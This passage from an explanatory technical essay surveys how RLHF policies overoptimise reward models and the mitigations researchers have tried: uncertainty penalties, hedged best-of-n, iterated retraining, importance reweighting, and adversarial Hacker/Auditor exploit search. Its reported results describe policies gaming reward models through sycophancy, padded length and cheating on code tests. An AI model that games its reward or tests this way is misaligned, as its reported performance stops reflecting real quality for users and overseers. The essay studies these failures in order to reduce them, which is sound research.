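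A check based on the reward model's embedding can flag only differences that the embedding represents. If the network gives almost the same embedding to a correct drug dose and a wrong one, the wrong dose will look as familiar as the correct one. An exploit that combines ordinary features in ordinary proportions will also look familiar.

Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each response. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, points out that this variance measures ambiguity in human judgements rather than gaps in what the reward model has learned. If people split evenly over whether a joke is funny, they will still be split after ten thousand more ratings, although by then the reward model will predict the split very accurately. Penalising this variance would steer the policy away from contentious responses but could fail to deter exploits that rely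 on unfamiliar ones.

### Uncertainty-aware reward models in 2026

*RewardUQ* compares several of these methods. It counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of plausible reward for the two responses don't overlap, and checks how often confident predictions are right and wrong. Model size and initialization affected the results more than the choice of method. Most earlier projects had started from a general language model, and *RewardUQ* concludes that many would have done better with one already tuned for reward modelling. These tests use preference data, so they don't establish whether the uncertainty estimates stay reliable when a policy is trained to maximize the reward.

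*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains policies with less weight on unreliable rewards in each update, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Its uncertainty estimates come from conformal prediction, which uses a reward model's errors on held-out data to set ranges that should contain a chosen share of new cases. The standard guarantee for conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, but they resemble them less as training changes the policy's outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a 93.6% drop in reward hacking, but in simple grid worlds, which allow far less unfamiliar behaviour than language does.

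There is much less evidence about reward models that reason before scoring. The methods in *RewardUQ* attach an uncertainty estimate to a score computed from an embedding. With a reasoning judge, a developer could instead ask for a verdict several times and measure the spread, or ask the judge how confident it is. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* allows for estimates obtained by prompting as well as from ensembles. Repeated verdicts have the same weakness as an ensemble with shared pretraining. A judge that confuses an assertive tone with correctness may do so in every sample, so the verdicts will agree even when they are wrong. Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate reasoning judges often trained worse policies, which suggests that these uncertainty estimates should be tested directly by training a policy against the judge.

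### Hedging in best-of-n

Developers can also be cautious when they choose among finished responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with some better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses and $C$ is the average of $w^2$ from the previous section, a measure of how far the better policy is from the reference policy. The first term covers the risk of missing a good response, and the second the risk of picking an overrated one. With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the sum is lowest at n = 400, where it is 0.03. At n = 10,000 it is 0.1.

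Their alternative uses the multipliers from the chi-squared penalty. It draws a batch of responses, computes the threshold from their scores, and then goes through the batch, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier and returning the first one accepted. Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 8. Best-of-20 returns the response scored 8 in 99.7% of cases. With β = 4, the alternative returns it about 58% of the time, however many responses it draws. The best guarantee for this method is proportional to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.002 in the earlier example, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

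The experiments are less clear-cut. On school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. The alternative had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the alternative, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

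Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, hedge by choosing at random among the n responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Another of their methods draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution and picks the highest-scoring one. This closely approximates the policy that a KL penalty would produce, without any training.

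To choose the setting, they score a sample of responses with both the proxy and a trusted judge, then solve for the point where true reward stops rising. Under their assumptions, the curve turns at most once, so this point is easy to find. In one test, the proxy ranked 60,000 responses correctly except for the top 5%, whose order it reversed. From about n = 50, the tuned random choice gave a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

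Both methods use only the scores, so they discount all high scores and can't distinguish a score of 8 based on thousands of similar ratings from one that is a guess. The calibration sample also has to contain the errors that matter, and a trusted judge isn't always available.

### The price of caution

Pessimism also lowers the scores of good responses that are unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty meant to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. Atypical responses include elegant proofs that take an unusual route and refusals in languages that the rated data barely cover.

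Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar responses deserve their scores. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 7, and the unfamiliar answers that score 9 are worth either 9 or 3. If half of them are worth 9, they average 6 and the familiar answer is the better choice. If 80% are, they average 7.8 and choosing the familiar answer loses 0.8 points on average. But a developer who estimates that share from ordinary samples will probably overestimate it, since optimisation selects for overrated answers.

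How much caution is justified also depends on the stakes. An answer worth 3 might be a dull poem or advice to take a dangerous dose, and most people would give up 0.8 points on average to avoid the dangerous dose but not the poem. Hahami and colleagues also derive a second formula, from different assumptions, in which uncertainty raises a response's score instead of lowering it, so uncertainty alone is not a reason for a developer to be cautious.

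A pessimistic policy can also stay too cautious because it avoids the outputs whose grades would reduce the uncertainty. In the first example, the policy never writes a dialogue, so nobody grades a second one, and the lower bound stays at 5.0 unless someone requests more grades. If the next 15 dialogues also averaged 9, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the lower bound would rise to 8.0, well above plain paragraphs.

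## How much does updating the reward model during training help?

A pessimistic policy avoids responses that few people have rated. Ordinary training instead produces many responses that the reward model overrates, which is harmful if the reward model is frozen but useful if people keep rating. In iterated RLHF, the developer repeats the whole training loop, so people rate each new policy's responses and see the reward model's mistakes that the policy found.

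The earlier reward model scores one response in a thousand at 8 when it is worth −2. After two updates of the simplified training, these flawed responses are common enough to show up in a small sample. If new ratings then correct their score to −2, the flawed share is 1.2% after two more updates, and the average true reward is 0.96. With the frozen reward model, the flawed share at the same point was 64% and the average true reward was −0.93.

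In the Atari experiments, where frozen reward models failed badly, continued feedback limited such failures to temporary drops.

### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much iteration should help. A single run that drifts a distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ earns a true reward of $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Now divide the same distance into $k$ equal stretches and refit the reward model before each one. If every stretch behaves like a new run, it earns $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln (d/k))$, and all $k$ together earn

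$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The gain over a single run is therefore $\beta d \ln k$. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.25) and a total distance of 8, the prediction looks like this:

| Rounds | KL divergence within each round (nats) | Gain from iteration | Predicted true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 3.41 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 5.55 | 6.19 |

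Going from 4 rounds to 16 adds as much as going from 1 to 4, but takes twelve extra rounds instead of three.

The derivation assumes that distances add up, so four rounds that each move the policy by 2 take it 8 from its starting point. This is plausible because KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root grew roughly linearly. The derivation also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. This is less plausible because a policy that has already made the easy improvements should gain less from the next round, and a reward model with more data should make fewer mistakes.

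The α term doesn't change with $k$. Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the shortfall reflected in α to regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise spread evenly over all responses. Refitting the reward model on the same amount of data replaces one set of random errors with another of about the same size, so noise wastes the same share of the optimization in every round.

The formula predicts that if each round stopped at its own peak, $k$ rounds would raise true reward $k$ times as much as one. Sixteen rounds in our example would then raise it by 16 standard deviations, which no real policy could plausibly do. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they warn that it must fail beyond some number of rounds.

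### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

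After one round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once drift exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high drift if each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round, but a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The gains began to level off after three rounds.

The formula predicts diminishing returns too. Of the total gain from four rounds, half should come from the second round, 29% from the third and 21% from the fourth. The experiments support the direction of this prediction but provide little evidence about its size. The best-performing setting restarted the policy every time, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes, and Wolf and colleagues did not estimate α or β.

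They also tested three ways of handling comparisons from earlier rounds. Pooling all the comparisons worked better than using only the latest 1,000 or a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others, so its lead doesn't prove that old comparisons are especially valuable. The reward model trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data in round four than in round one, yet it held up much better, so some of the benefit of updating must come from where the labels were collected.

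Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's responses had lost much of their variety, so reinforcement learning had few distinct responses to choose between. Averaging the weights of the old and new policies gave steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs. In the rare-flaw example, under 0.01% of responses are flawed after four updates if the policy restarts with the corrected reward model, compared with 1.2% if training continues from the damaged policy. However, restarting also discards useful learning, which each round then has to repeat.

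### How many labels does the loop need?

Wolf and colleagues didn't compare four rounds of 1,000 labels with 4,000 labels collected at the start. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a 9-billion-parameter policy. A reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human raters. The offline method collected all its preference comparisons on responses from the starting policy. A periodic method retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online method adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every 64.

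The best version was online and also used uncertainty to choose what to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. The offline method kept its best saved policy, so the gap isn't only due to stopping too late. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons with this version would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

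Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even with newly labeled comparisons at every step. Adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response fixed this. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of beating another. The usual signals are +0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. Adding 0.02 changes them to +0.12 and −0.08, so training encourages winners slightly more than it discourages losers.

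A developer who retrains the reward model in separate rounds has to decide how to divide the labels between them. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but rounds of 1,000 were enough for Wolf and colleagues, so the minimum depends on the models and the task. Later rounds can be small if each reward model is trained on the labels from all rounds so far, because only the first model then has to learn from a single batch.

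### Which responses should people judge?

The obvious method, comparing two random responses from the current policy, can fail once an exploit has spread, because a pair in which both responses use the same trick provides no evidence about the trick. The story-writing policy described earlier began 94% of its stories with the same line. Only 11% of random pairs from such a policy would contain one story with the line and one without. If the starting policy never used the line, comparing each new story with one from the starting policy would test the line in 94% of pairs.

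Disagreement between reward models can help find responses for people to label, but mainly when it is extreme. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement between two models that differed only in their random seed. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the models. This suggests having people label the responses with unusually large disagreement, plus a random sample to catch errors that both models share.

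Raters can also choose which behaviours to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges a simulated robot's movements in a tree of similar behaviours. Raters pick two groups and say which is closer to what they want. Experts recorded 87% more preferences than with ordinary pairs, and in a separate test with simulated raters, the trained policies earned 69% more reward. The method may not work as well for language models, because people can take in a group of short videos at a glance but not a group of essays.

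### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to make better use of the ones they have. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model usually can't represent human judgement exactly, so it learns the best approximation for the responses in its training data. The best approximation for the current policy's responses may be different, so standard training can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the old kind of responses.

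Suppose a reward model can only draw a straight line from an answer's length to its reward, but people actually prefer medium length.

| Length | True reward | Old policy's share | New policy's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 2% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 8% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 2% | 40% | 20 |

The line that best fits the old policy's answers rises by 1.13 points per unit of length, however many grades people provide. Training therefore keeps making answers longer, although the new policy's answers are already too long. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each answer by the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With these weights, the same grades give a line that falls by 1.13 points per unit, and training starts to shorten the answers. When people compare two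 answers instead of grading one, the weight is the product of the two answers' ratios.

The method needs examples of the new behaviour in the old data. If nobody had rated an answer of length 5, no weighting could make up for the missing rating. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the data grow but is proportional to the largest weight. For text, the weights can be very large. If each token in two 100-token responses became 10% more likely, the weight of that pair would be about 190 million.

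In their language experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02, so the comparisons had nearly equal weights. Even so, when judged by a gold model on Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

Much of this gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty. Each time Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model, they also began measuring the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single set of runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Weakening the penalty measured from the original policy did not match the full method. The evidence for reweighting is stronger in their two-dimensional toy problem, where they used the full weights and the policy came close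 to the optimum after three stages. For language models, the argument for reweighting is sound, but there is little evidence that the weights themselves help.

### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues also avoid new labels. As the policy processes a response, its network computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Their reward model, R2M, takes the last layer of these hidden states as input, along with the response. After each policy update, they train R2M on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompt. This takes little compute because it changes only the final scoring head and the part that processes the hidden states.

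R2M, which updates the reward model's scoring head during training and uses the policy's hidden states, raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the scoring head without the hidden states reached 31.0%, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states did seem to contribute. R2M was also more accurate on held-out preferences than the original reward model, at about 78% compared with 72.3%.

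But R2M creates its own labels. If it overrates apologies, an apologetic response will often get the top score and become the "preferred" one in the next pair, which pushes the score for apologies up further. An accuracy test on ordinary preferences might not detect this. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a similar method that improves the reward model on the policy's own responses without outside labels. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can end up with the same blind spots when they adapt to each other. Hidden states may help a reward model use what it has already learned, but they can't provide information about what people think of a new behaviour.

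### Searching for exploits on purpose

A developer can train a second policy to look for errors in the reward model instead of waiting for the main policy to find them. Bukharin and colleagues reward this adversary for responses that the target reward model scores above average and another reward model scores very low. They pair about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary ones, label the ordinary ones as better without asking human annotators, and retrain the target model from scratch.

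The adversary found different flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. So the automatic labels are mostly right, though for some models up to about a fifth may be wrong.

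Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best scores rose only slightly, so the repairs mainly delayed the decline. Accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%). The adversary stopped finding flaws after two rounds. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The whole process used three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

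An adversary that relies on disagreement can't find errors that both reward models share. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use a different kind of opponent. A "Hacker" policy tries to earn high scores from a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" network learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During normal training, the reward is the original score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the response is genuine. With a power of 2, a response that scores 8 keeps 6.3 points if the Auditor's confidence is 0.89, but only 0.35 if it is 0.21. (This works only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score would raise it.)

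The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The fourth row is a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses, without the Auditor.

| Method | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
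| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues suggest that the policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, while the Auditor checks every response. But they retrained the reward model only once, so the comparison doesn't show how the Auditor would compare with repeated retraining.

The Auditor's protection also depends on which exploits the Hacker found, and it can be weak against other kinds. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised exploits based on length fairly well, but was only slightly better than chance at recognising cheating on code. Using it in training reduced that cheating from 61% to 48%, whereas using an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 20%.

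In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by examining the policy they are training. Periodically, a language model reads the policy's recent responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies these penalties to every later response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and improved results on outside benchmarks. The gains persisted even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. The method still depends on the language model recognising bad habits.

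### Mistakes that raters don't notice

Human raters have the same limitation. Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. each used one model both to label the responses and to judge the final policy, so their raters were never wrong by the standard used to judge the policy.

Suppose a policy has learned to give two kinds of wrong answer, one clumsy and one polished. Raters prefer an honest answer to the clumsy one 95% of the time, but to the polished one only 30% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to new comparisons scores the clumsy answer 2.9 points below the honest one and the polished answer 0.85 points above it. The next round of training removes the clumsy answers and makes the polished ones more common.

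The developer can repeat the earlier check with careful raters in every round. If those raters preferred the honest answer to the polished one 80% of the time, about twenty such pairs would usually be enough to detect the preference. The developer should then spend money on better judgements of these answers before buying more judgements of the old kind.
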